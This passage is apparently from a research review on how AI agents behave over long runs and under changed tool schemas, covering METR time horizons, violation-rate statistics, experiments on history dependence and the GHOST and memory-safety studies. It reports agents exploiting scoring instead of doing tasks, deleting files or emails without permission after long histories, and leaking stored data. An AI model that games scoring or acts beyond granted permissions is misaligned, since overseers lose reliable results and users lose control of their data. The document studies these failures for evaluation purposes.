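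In every variation of that analysis, the horizon's doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues had estimated at about seven months between 2019 and 2025, changed by less than 10%. The trend across models is therefore much more reliable than any single value, but a company needs the single values to place a particular test task on an axis.

Some task lengths are time budgets rather than completion times. For seven research-engineering tasks, people had eight hours to do as well as they could. METR rated each task at eight hours and counted an agent's run as a success if it matched the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on it. A different budget would have changed both the rated length and the success threshold.

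The results also depend on how the work is graded. METR mostly uses automatic tests, and it reports that agents do substantially worse when reviewers judge their work as a whole. Its staff also check for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct those scores.

### The shortage of very long tasks

Measuring a long horizon requires tasks that the best models still fail, and METR has been running out of them. In version 1.1 of its suite, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's February progress report (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that stronger models could do better on few of its tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

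Timing people on longer tasks is slow and expensive. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so a 100-hour task would occupy four professionals for two and a half working weeks each, and some of them would probably fail. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task durations in the current suite are expert estimates instead of timings. According to METR's note on limitations, most of the longer tasks in the original study had no human timings. The durations are therefore least certain for the long tasks needed to test new models.

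In November 2026, METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as more open-ended and, by METR's estimates, far longer than those in the original suite. One task was to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of the models' results useful. Such tasks require judgement and have no automatic test of success, so models may fail at them for reasons other than length.

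### Where human time predicts success

Human working time is a good proxy for difficulty only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. This was true in METR's original suite, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates across tasks.

Difficulty doesn't rise uniformly with log human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between the two with a flexible curve and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This may be partly because short tasks involve fixed overhead for people. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues saw people spend 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit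 an answer.

For other kinds of work, the evidence is mixed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports a strong relationship between task length and success on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and a weak one on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop given how much longer the videos were. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate significantly with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

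These two cases are weaker evidence against human working time as a measure of task length than they seem, because neither measured it. A person can skip through an hour-long video in a few minutes, and a client may pay a lot for a quick repair. Nguyen and Fithian cite more direct evidence from Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

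METR's explanation for the video results is that answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps. If this is right, human time predicts success on software tasks largely because it tracks the number of steps that have to go well, which is closer to required length.

Tasks that take humans the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for AI agents across domains. METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. On OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks in that estimate, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its developers examined. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in changing environments, than on other tasks of the same human duration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in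 AI are Wrong*, uses internal data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's figures greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

### Human task duration as an axis of shift

There is a reasonable case for using human working time to describe how far a test goes beyond training. It stays the same when the model or scaffold changes, and it doesn't increase when an agent gets stuck. It applies equally to invoices, contracts and code, whereas ten calls in one toolset may do as much as a thousand in another. Clients already describe their work in hours and days.

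The argument against measuring a task's length by human working time is that a task can take a person a long time for different reasons. It may have many parts or one very hard part, or it may require knowledge the person has to look up. In the recordings that Kwa and colleagues studied, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding. An agent that already has this information skips that work.

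To see how the measures can diverge, suppose the company compares the hundred renames with the four-stage migration and obtains these invented figures:

| Measure | Hundred renames | Four-stage migration |
|---|---|---|
| Required length | 100 calls | 25 calls |
| Separately checkable stages | 100 | 4 |
| Dependency depth | 1 | 4 |
| Human working time | 50 minutes | 8 hours |

The renames take a person 50 minutes, and the migration takes almost ten times as long. But a competent agent could finish the migration well within 40 calls, the length of the longest run in the assistant's training, while the renames would take at least 100. If long histories make the assistant less likely to follow the deletion rule, the renames are the more demanding test.

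METR would count the renames as a half-minute task rather than a 50-minute one, because it treats work that people could easily split among themselves as a short task repeated. Similarly, it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task. This convention is sensible for measuring difficulty, but an agent that does all the renames in one run still accumulates a history of 100 calls. If the job were to delete the files instead, the agent would also have 100 opportunities to act without permission.

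Human working time is also hard to vary on its own. The company cannot turn a one-hour task into an eight-hour task without adding parts, dependencies, difficulty or unfamiliar material. If the assistant started deleting files without permission on tasks that take people more than four hours, any of these additions could be the cause.

A developer would also struggle to state the range of task lengths used in training. METR's timings took about 2,500 hours for 170 tasks. At that rate, timing a training set of 6,000 similar tasks would take roughly 90,000 hours, so the developer would almost certainly have to rely on estimates.

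An agent's time horizon is even less suited than a task's human duration to supporting claims about safe behaviour. It is based on whether the agent completed tasks, and few tasks in METR's original suite penalised a single mistake. An assistant that finished a four-hour task but also deleted an unrelated folder would count as successful unless the scoring checked that folder.

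## Whether a longer run is a shift or only more chances to fail

Suppose the office assistant deletes a file without permission in 5% of its short runs and 63% of its long ones. The assistant may not be getting any worse as it works. A long run usually contains more points at which it could break the rule, so even a small, fixed chance at each point makes a violation more likely over the whole run.

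### What a constant rate predicts

Each of these points is a violation opportunity. For the deletion rule, one arises whenever the task gives the assistant some reason to delete a file and the user hasn't approved the deletion. Suppose the assistant breaks the rule at a share $r$ of its opportunities, whatever happened earlier in the run. It gets through one opportunity cleanly with probability $1-r$, and through $n$ in a row with probability $(1-r)^n$, so

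$$P(\text{at least one violation}) = 1-(1-r)^n$$

With $r$ at 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation is 4.9% in a run with 50 opportunities and 63% in a run with 1,000. Runs with 1,000 opportunities average one violation, but some contain two or three and others none.

An evaluator can also work backwards from an observed figure to $r$. If 85% of the runs with 1,000 opportunities contained a violation, $r$ would have to be about 0.19%. The assistant's average rate would then be almost twice as high in long runs as in short ones, which is a real change but far smaller than a comparison of 4.9% with 85% suggests. The average does not show when the change occurred. The rate could have been 0.19% throughout, or 0.1% in the first half of the run and 0.28% in the second.

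The formula assumes that opportunities are independent, which is rarely true of an agent. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound that doesn't need this assumption. If the chance of a violation is at least $\epsilon$ at every opportunity, given any violation-free history, then the chance of at least one violation in $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. With enough opportunities, a violation becomes practically certain. A rate that stays above zero doesn't guarantee this if it shrinks quickly enough. If it started at 0.1% and halved at each opportunity, the total chance would never reach 0.2%.

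### Tasks with different rates

An agent can behave the same throughout each run but have different violation rates on different tasks. Suppose the assistant never breaks the rule on half of the company's tasks and breaks it at 0.2% of opportunities on the other half. The average rate is still 0.1%, and 4.8% of runs with 50 opportunities contain a violation, almost the same as before. But with 1,000 opportunities, about 43% of runs contain one instead of 63%, because half of the runs never do and 86% of the others do.

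An evaluator who knew only the 63% baseline would see 43% and wrongly conclude that the assistant had become more careful in long runs. The evaluator would also mistake an observed 63% for a constant rate, when with this mixture of tasks the share can't exceed 50% unless the assistant has started breaking the rule on tasks where it used to be safe.

Looking only at runs that are still clean doesn't help. After 1,000 opportunities, the riskier tasks make up only about 12% of the clean runs, so the rate at the next opportunity is about 0.024%, a quarter of what it was at the start. The rate falls because many of the riskier runs have dropped out of the group, even though the assistant hasn't improved on any task.

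A safer method is to count every opportunity and every violation, including those after the first in a run. Both versions of the assistant average one violation per 1,000 opportunities, so this per-opportunity rate correctly shows no change. The method works only if the scaffold lets runs continue after a violation and the mix of tasks is the same early and late in the runs.

### Ord's half-life and the replies to it

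Researchers have had much the same argument about METR's time horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. In survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail, this chance is called the hazard rate. Under a constant hazard rate, success declines exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

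If this hypothesis is right, the 80% horizon should be $\ln(0.8)/\ln(0.5)$, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged that an exponential curve with one parameter fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, but he didn't test this formally. He suggested that, if the hypothesis was right, long tasks probably consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them can ruin the whole task, and agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

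Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, whereas Ord's constant-hazard model predicts a ratio of three. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than the model implies, as it would if the hazard declined during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that an analysis by Hamilton found such a decline for the best models and a steeper one for humans. Ord then gave up his hypothesis and concluded in 2026 that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

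Zhao argues that this conclusion doesn't follow either, because tasks differ in how risky they are per minute. Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his original essay that averaging such tasks makes the hazard appear to decline even when it is constant within each task, as in the company's mixture of safe and risky tasks. Zhao proves that this averaging can account for any curve of METR's form whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Such a curve is equally compatible with a hazard that rises within every task.

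Repeated runs contain more information. Two attempts at a one-hour task involve as much exposure as one attempt at a two-hour task, so if each task's hazard is constant, both one-hour attempts should succeed as often as a single two-hour attempt. If they succeed more often than that, the second hour of a long task must be riskier than a repeat of the first. Zhao applied this test to METR's public data. For five frontier models in the original release, the results were inconsistent with a constant or falling hazard, contrary to Ord's revised view. In the larger version 1.1 suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

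This reanalysis relies on the assumption that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data can't confirm this because they don't include any task at two lengths. Zhao also acknowledges that the results might only reflect the loose relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is. The debate therefore doesn't settle whether agents get worse during a task. It is also about the chance of failing a task per minute it would take a human, while the company needs to know the chance of breaking a rule per opportunity.

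Experimenters can avoid comparing different tasks by generating the same kind of task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with nine models and 10,664 runs and reports that success follows a "geometric law" as tasks get longer. An agent with 95% reliability per step would succeed on 66% of eight-step tasks and 19% of 32-step tasks. Constant reliability produces this geometric decline, so despite the paper's title, the decline doesn't require agents to become less reliable as a run goes on.

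### Compounding, harder stages and history dependence

Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why agents fail more often on longer tasks. First, errors may simply compound because more stages have to go well, as in the constant-rate model. Second, the stages themselves may be harder, since long tasks often include more ambiguous or specialised work. Third, the agent may do worse at a given stage because of what has accumulated earlier in the run, such as a long transcript, its own mistakes or files it has changed. Only this third explanation, history dependence, implies that the length of the run has changed how the agent behaves.

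To detect more than compounding, Peng and colleagues propose starting the agent at each stage from a checkpoint, a saved state in which the earlier stages are complete and correct. Let $q_i$ be the agent's chance of passing stage $i$ from its checkpoint. The product of these chances is the expected success rate on the whole task, and the horizon residual compares it with the rate in uninterrupted runs:

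$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i, \qquad \Gamma_H = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

In their example, a coding agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it attempts them separately. The expected success rate on all four is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. If the agent completes only 10% of the full tasks, the residual is 1.41, so it succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. Compounding alone would explain a drop from 80% to about 41%.

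The same calculation works for the deletion rule if each opportunity to violate it counts as a stage and each decision not to counts as a success. If the violation rate measured from clean checkpoints is 0.1% per opportunity, 37% of runs with 1,000 opportunities should be free of violations. If only 15% are, the residual is 0.9.

A positive residual shows that the full run went worse than the checkpoints predicted, but not why. The coding agent might have damaged the repository with its early edits or lost track of its goal in a long transcript. The checkpoints could also have made the separate stages too easy, since an agent that starts at "now update the API" doesn't have to work out how to divide the task. Four separate attempts may also get more tokens and retries in total than one long attempt.

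Comparing the stages one by one helps only a little, because a mistake in the first repair may have no visible effect until the third. Two reasonable sets of checkpoints can produce residuals with opposite signs, in which case Peng and colleagues advise against drawing any firm conclusion. A residual near zero can also mislead, because an agent might learn something useful about the repository while its transcript becomes more distracting, and the two effects could cancel out.

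Estimating residuals also takes a lot of data. Suppose the researchers ran the four repairs and the full task 50 times each, with five successes on the full task. Peng and colleagues' approximate formula for the uncertainty would then put the true shortfall anywhere from a factor of 1.7 to almost 10.

None of the reviewed studies carried out the whole procedure. But several changed an agent's history while keeping the later task the same, which gives more direct evidence of history dependence than a falling success curve does.

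### Experiments that change the history

The most tightly controlled experiment is in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

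Compounding would reduce the share of perfect runs even if the model never got worse at addition. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately, checking whether the model had updated its previous total correctly even if that total was already wrong. Per-turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why accuracy declined over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the text. Any further decline when errors are added at the same length must come from the errors. Smaller models showed both effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost unaffected by length, but they still made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes. The researchers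 call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning and suggest that the models continue the pattern in their history.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning of this simple kind may matter less than it did. Sinha and colleagues also read published annotations of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. However, an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know how to do the task, rather than because the mistake is in its history.

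Keeping a running total is also very different from following a safety rule. Peng and colleagues cite a somewhat closer case, an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models played repeated social-dilemma games, where players can cooperate or exploit each other. When the experimenters replaced the visible history with invented records of cooperation and kept the prompt the same length, the models largely went back to cooperating. By analogy, one unauthorised deletion in the assistant's history might make a second more likely, but neither experiment tested this.

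In practical work, an agent's earlier actions also change its environment. ChainSWE, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues that Peng and colleagues describe, consists of 100 chains of bugs from 54 software projects. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from the correct version. Harder bugs don't explain the gap, because the bugs are the same in both conditions, and neither does ordinary compounding, because each bug is scored separately. But the agent may be as competent as before and have worse code to work with. The assistant is in a similar position when it finds two quarterly reports on the drive, one of which it wrote itself.

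SWE-Milestone, by Deng and colleagues, shows a larger gap that is harder to interpret. It has 98 milestones in seven code repositories. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted each milestone from a prepared state, but the best score was 38% when they worked continuously on one codebase. On scikit-learn, one agent scored 93.2% from prepared states and 21.1% in continuous work. Nobody has used the separate scores to predict the continuous ones, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from compounding, such as when a milestone fails because an earlier one it depends on failed.

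Results from uncontrolled runs are weaker still. In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming projects, the scaffold summarised the history in 71 runs. None of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Summarising may have caused the failures, or struggling agents may have produced more text and so needed summaries more often.

### Rules at a distance and growing memory

Shen and colleagues' GHOST experiment concerns safety rules directly, and one of its scenarios has a rule much like the deletion rule. A user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. After a long series of harmless exchanges, the user asks it to continue the clean-up but doesn't repeat the rule. GHOST has 103 such scenarios, including tasks with files, payments and calendars. Each has four versions, with a short or long history and with or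 without a reminder of the rule when the task resumes.

GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the history was long and the user didn't repeat the rule, and in 1.0% of runs in each of the other three versions. The resumed task was the same in all four, and neither a long history nor a missing reminder had a measurable effect on unsafe completions by itself. In all seven models, leaving out the reminder reduced safe completions by 5.0 to 36.7 percentage points more after a long history than after a short one. For weaker models, some of this extra loss came from runs in which the agent didn't finish the task rather than from violations.

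These long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, which would be well within the office assistant's training range, since its longest training runs reached 23,500 visible tokens. An agent's behavior can evidently depend on its history while the agent is still within its training distribution. The experiment also tested rules that a user had stated in the conversation, and a model's adherence to a rule that the company has trained into it may depend less on where the wording appears.

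An agent carries information from one session to the next in its memory rather than in a transcript. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how an agent's safety changed as its memory filled with routine work. It began with a cautionary example in which an email agent worked through 1,867 messages from an Enron employee's mailbox. The agent's cumulative violations rose over time, but so did those of a version with no memory. A cumulative count can never fall, and the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive because the company was approaching collapse.

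Their main experiment therefore used the same 40 test questions throughout. They simulated assistants in a medical practice and a university registrar's office, saved the memory after every 200 interactions, and tested each saved copy without letting the agent store anything new. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from memory. The violation rate reached 30% to 50% with memory systems that searched widely through old records, but stayed at about 10% to 20% with a system that kept only recent items. Most of the increase remained when they shuffled the past interactions, so the accumulated content seems to matter more than its order.

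These rates aren't estimates for ordinary use, because many of the questions had already caused violations in a pilot. Some increase also follows from the definition, since an empty memory can't leak one patient's records to another and each new record adds something to leak. The increase could therefore come from a growing amount of dangerous material in memory rather than less careful behaviour.

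A second experiment, with coding assistants that store their memory in plain files, avoids this difficulty. The dangerous item, a saved note describing a workflow that exposed passwords or keys, stayed the same, while the amount of unrelated, harmless memory around it varied from nothing to 20,000 tokens. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested. With only 20 test tasks, the individual figures are rough. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, a difference of four tasks. Still, an increase in all seven cases is fairly good evidence that the surrounding memory affected how the agents treated the note.

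### Counting per run and per opportunity

In these experiments, the researchers decided when the agent would face a decision. In ordinary runs, the number of chances to fail depends on the task and on how far the agent gets. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in a benchmark for robots in simulated kitchens and on tabletops. Each safety rule has a trigger; picking up an object, for example, triggers the requirement to hold it steadily until release. The main measure is the number of violations divided by the number of triggers.

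Total violations and violations per trigger rank the dangers differently. In the kitchen tasks, collisions and bad contacts are the most frequent violations by total count. Per trigger, though, they are about as common as failures to put an object down stably, which the robots have far fewer chances to commit. A developer who looked only at totals would concentrate on collisions and might overlook how unreliable the robots are at putting objects down.

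On longer kitchen tasks, violations per trigger rose from about 0.03 to about 0.075. Suppose a short task has 10 triggers and a long one has 40, and treat these two rates as probabilities. At 0.03 per trigger, the chance of at least one violation is 26% for the short task and 70% for the long one. At 0.075, the long task's chance rises to 96%. In this hypothetical case, most of the increase in the chance of a violation between the short and long tasks comes from the additional triggers, although the robots also became less reliable at each one.

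Huang and colleagues call the increase in violations per trigger a genuine loss of reliability, but it is not clear evidence of history dependence. The long tasks may include more awkward objects and tighter spaces, and different rules may apply, which could shift the pooled figure. Failed runs also had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per trigger as successful ones, so a higher failure rate on long tasks could account for part of the increase. Huang and colleagues describe only one of the robot models as memory-based. Most of the others probably act on little more than their current camera images, so a growing record of past actions is unlikely to explain the increase in their violations.

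Differences in capability can distort per-run figures in a similar way. An assistant that gives up after five calls rarely gets far enough to decide whether to delete something, while a better one makes dozens of these decisions. If the company compared violations per run, an upgrade could look less safe even if the new model handled each decision as well as the old one.

### When a horizon is genuinely longer

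If more chances to fail are not enough to make a longer run a distribution shift, a reasonable criterion is that the agent makes its later decisions from histories that the training runs could not have produced. A history here includes everything from the past that can affect the decision: the text the model reads, any saved notes and the state of the files.

| Job for the office assistant | More calls than any training run? | Histories beyond training? |
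|---|---|---|
| 25 separate sessions of 40 calls, with unrelated files and no shared memory | Only in total | No |
| One run of 1,000 calls with the full history kept | Yes | Yes, from call 41 |
| One run of 1,000 calls with only the ten latest calls visible | Yes | Perhaps, depending on the files it has changed |
| A six-call session that uses notes from an earlier day | No | Yes, if training included no saved notes |

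In the first job, every decision resembles one the assistant could have met in training. If it still breaks the rule at 0.1% of opportunities, the company has measured how often its training fails, and no shift is needed to explain it. Defining a shift by the number of calls would miss the one in the fourth job.

The criterion can't refer to exact histories, because almost any run produces a sequence of words that never appeared in training. The evaluator has to say which features matter, such as how far back the rule appears, how many mistakes came earlier or how long ago a permission was given, and whether training could have produced those values. This is easy to settle for length if training had a hard limit of 40 calls. It's much harder for mistakes, because a training run could have contained almost any number of them. For features like that, the evaluator has to relax "could not have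 produced" to "almost never produced", which makes the shift a matter of degree.

Meeting the criterion doesn't mean that the agent will behave worse. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested remained accurate after 99 wrong answers, a history they would hardly ever have produced on their own. GPT-5.5, by contrast, overlooked rules after histories of a length that its training very probably included, although OpenAI hasn't published the details. The criterion identifies a shift in what the agent faces, and the per-opportunity rate measures whether the agent's behaviour changes as a result.

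### Whether exposure is all that matters

For a client of the company deciding whether to use the assistant at all, it doesn't matter whether a longer run raises the rate of violations or only adds chances for them. The decision depends on the expected number of violations and the damage each one does. If the assistant faces 1,000 deletion decisions a month, there is a 63% chance that it will delete something without permission, even if its rate of violations per decision stays constant. A company that reported only a reassuring per-opportunity rate would be hiding that risk. Some safeguards also work whatever the cause. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a program that checked each action before it ran reduced unsafe completions by Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, from 31.1% to 2.1%.

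Other remedies depend on the cause. Suppose that 85% of the client's 1,000-decision runs contain a violation. If the rate is 0.19% per decision throughout, splitting the work into 25 fresh sessions doesn't help, because the client still has 1,000 decisions at the same rate. If the rate is 0.1% in fresh sessions and rises only as the history grows, splitting the work lowers that share to 63%. Repeating the rule would help in the situation that Shen and colleagues studied, but would do little about a drive that the assistant has already filled with duplicate files.

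The cause also determines which tests the client can rely on. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, the company needs roughly 3,000 opportunities without a violation. If history makes no difference, it can collect them from 75 runs with 40 opportunities each. Otherwise, those runs are weak evidence about the nine-hundredth decision in a long run, and the company has to test decisions that come that late.

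## Renamed and rearranged tools that do the same thing

The company also wanted to know whether the office assistant would still follow the deletion rule after its tools changed. Some changes affect only how a tool looks to the model. If IT renames "delete_file" to "remove_item", the assistant reads a different schema, but calling the tool still removes the same file from the same drive. An evaluator needs a way to tell a renamed tool from one that does something else.

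### The translation test

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, treat a tool schema as one of many ways to write down the same set of possible actions. Under their test, a second schema is an equivalent interface if a program, the decoder, can translate calls written for it into the original actions, and those actions lead to the same end state. The decoder for schema $i$ is a function

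$$D_i : \tau_i \mapsto \hat{a}_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the sequence of calls the agent makes and $\hat{a}_i$ is the sequence of original actions that those calls carry out. To validate a rewritten schema, the researchers take a task whose correct actions they know, write those actions as calls under the new schema, run the calls, and check that the decoder returns the same actions. About 50,000 of these checks turned up three errors in their conversion software before they tested any model.

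The translation between old and new tool calls has to work in both directions. If IT removed the deletion tool, every remaining call would still have an old equivalent, but the assistant could no longer delete anything.

Four rewritten versions of "delete_file" pass the test for equivalence. The renamed version passes trivially. The version without a description also passes, because the call itself hasn't changed. But the description was "Permanently removes a file from the shared drive", and the assistant can't tell from the name alone whether the file goes to a recycle bin. An equivalent interface can therefore give the assistant less information than the original.

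In the third version, IT merges the file tools into one, and the assistant writes manage_files(action="delete") with the file's path to delete a file. The decoder uses the "action" argument to translate the call into an ordinary deletion. A safeguard that holds every call named "delete_file" for approval would miss this one, so the company would need to apply its safeguards to the decoded action instead of the tool's name.

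The fourth version spreads the deletion over three calls. The first opens a transaction, the second writes the path into it, and the third commits it. The decoder turns the three calls into one deletion, and a transaction that the assistant never commits into no action at all. The assistant has to have permission before it commits, because until then the file is still there. (This version also makes the run longer, so it changes more than the look of the tool.)

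A tool that moves files to a recycle bin for 30 days fails the test because the end state is different. A tool that deletes the file and also emails its owner passes only if the company counts just the contents of the drive as the end state, and not sent emails. The company therefore has to define the end state before it runs the test.

### Nine ways to rewrite a schema

Liu and colleagues built 12 simulated domains, such as a home thermostat, a calendar and a car's navigation system, with 168 operations in total. They wrote 2,748 tasks, each requiring one to six operations. An agent succeeds only if it performs exactly the right operations with the right arguments. When a call doesn't fit the schema, the environment returns an error message and the agent can try again.

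The researchers then rewrote the schemas with nine operators, most of which have several variants, producing 31 rewritten schemas besides the original. They tested nine open models on all 32 schemas and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13. The table shows each operator applied to the office assistant's tools, along with the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, under one variant of that operator in the study. Qwen3-4B succeeded 77% of the time with the original schemas, and differences of one or two points are probably noise.

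| Operator | What it would do to the assistant's tools | Qwen3-4B's success in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | One tool, manage_files, with an "action" argument | 36% |
| Split | A separate deletion tool for each folder | 76% |
| Nest arguments | The path goes inside an "options" object | 77% |
| Rename | "delete_file" becomes "fn_1748c5" | about 75% |
| Strip descriptions | The description is blank | 78% |
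| Reorder arguments | "move_file" lists the destination before the source | 78% |
| Transaction | Begin, write and commit | 28% |
| Reference resolution | Look up the file, receive a handle, delete by handle | 77% |
| Schema discovery | Request the list of available methods, then call one | 7% |

Success rates ranged from zero to 97% across all models and schemas, and some individual models covered most of that range. Gemma-4-12B, for example, succeeded on 79% of tasks under the original schemas and on none when each domain's tools were merged into one. The two closed models varied less, by 32 points each.

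Changes to the surface of a single tool generally did little harm. Nesting arguments, removing descriptions and reordering arguments changed each open model's success rate by at most four points. Replacing tool names with meaningless strings halved the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, from 54% to 27%, but changed every other open model's by at most three points. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effects to redundancy, because a model can pick the right tool from its name or its description, and each change left at least one of these intact. Descriptions matter more when names are less informative. On BFCL, one of four existing benchmarks the researchers rewrote in the same way, removing descriptions reduced the accuracy of the newer Qwen3.5-27B from 73% to 50%.

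Merging all of a domain's tools into a single tool lowered the open models' scores by a median of 19 points, whereas splitting tools lowered them only a little. The format of the merged tool's arguments also made a large difference. When the merged tool took its arguments in one nested object, every open model lost between 19 and 73 points. Even the two Qwen3.5 models, which had lost less than seven points with a flat list of arguments, fell to between 20% and 25%. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, uses this nested form, so a company could easily adopt it without expecting any effect on the agent.

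When the researchers merged functions into 12 tools of fixed sizes, seven of eight models scored 6 to 46 points higher with related functions grouped together than with functions grouped at random. The names of the merged tools made little difference. A "manage_files" tool that covered only file operations would probably do less harm than one that also handled email and calendars.

Multi-call protocols hurt performance the most. Transactions and schema discovery reduced most of the older open models to low success rates, often near zero, while the two Qwen3.5 models still succeeded on at least 75% of tasks. Needing another call isn't always harmful, since models that could handle reference resolution did at least as well with it as without it. The closed models struggled most with schemas that presented the tools of all 12 domains at once, so a company can't assume that the hardest change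 for one model will also be the hardest for another.

Brief checks can miss these problems. Six of the seven older open models followed the schema-discovery protocol on 67% to 100% of isolated instructions but succeeded on 3% to 29% of the tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend testing each schema on a sample of about 100 real tasks. A sample of that size ranked the schemas nearly as well as the full set of tasks did.

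### Rejected calls and wrong calls

Much of the damage from merging came from models writing the right action in the wrong form. They often called an original tool by name, although the merged schema accepted that name only as an argument value. When Liu and colleagues executed such calls instead of rejecting them, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate with fully merged tools rose by 69 points, almost to its level under the original schemas, so the model evidently knew which operation the task required.

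If the office assistant keeps calling "delete_file" when only "manage_files" exists, the failure is inconvenient but harmless, because the scaffold rejects the call and no file is deleted. In the study, merged tools mostly led to rejected calls, after which the agent got stuck. Schema discovery more often led to calls that the environment accepted despite wrong arguments, which with a deletion tool could delete the wrong file. The researchers classified these failures automatically and trust the classifications only for overall patterns.

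The main experiment measured task completion, so a drop of 19 points doesn't mean that agents broke 19% more rules. A small side experiment comes closer to the company's question. Liu and colleagues moved a policy from the system prompt to the description of the tool it governed, and Qwen3-4B's success rate on 160 tasks didn't change. But they tested only one small model, and they again measured how often it completed tasks under the policy, not how often it violated the policy.

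### What training on several schemas repairs

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 new requests, using either the original schemas alone or a rotation of seven that included the original. They used both supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated correct sequences of calls, and reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning on only the original schemas helped little with the difficult ones. Success rose from 36% to 47% with fully merged tools, from 28% to 30% with transactions and from 7% to 13% with schema discovery. Reinforcement learning on all seven schemas raised these figures to 79%, 62% and 75%, and slightly improved success under the original schemas. Fine-tuning on the seven schemas also fixed these weaknesses but lowered success under the original schemas by eight points.

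A separate fine-tuning experiment tested whether the gains carried over to schema changes that the training had left out:

| Schema change in the test | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 14.6 points |
| New combination of trained changes | 8.8 points |
| Stronger version of a trained change | 11.2 points |
| New operator | −2.4 points |
| New way of organising tools by class | 1.2 points |

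On the four existing benchmarks, the model trained on seven schemas gained an average of three points under the rewritten schemas from its training, but only 0.3 points under the others.

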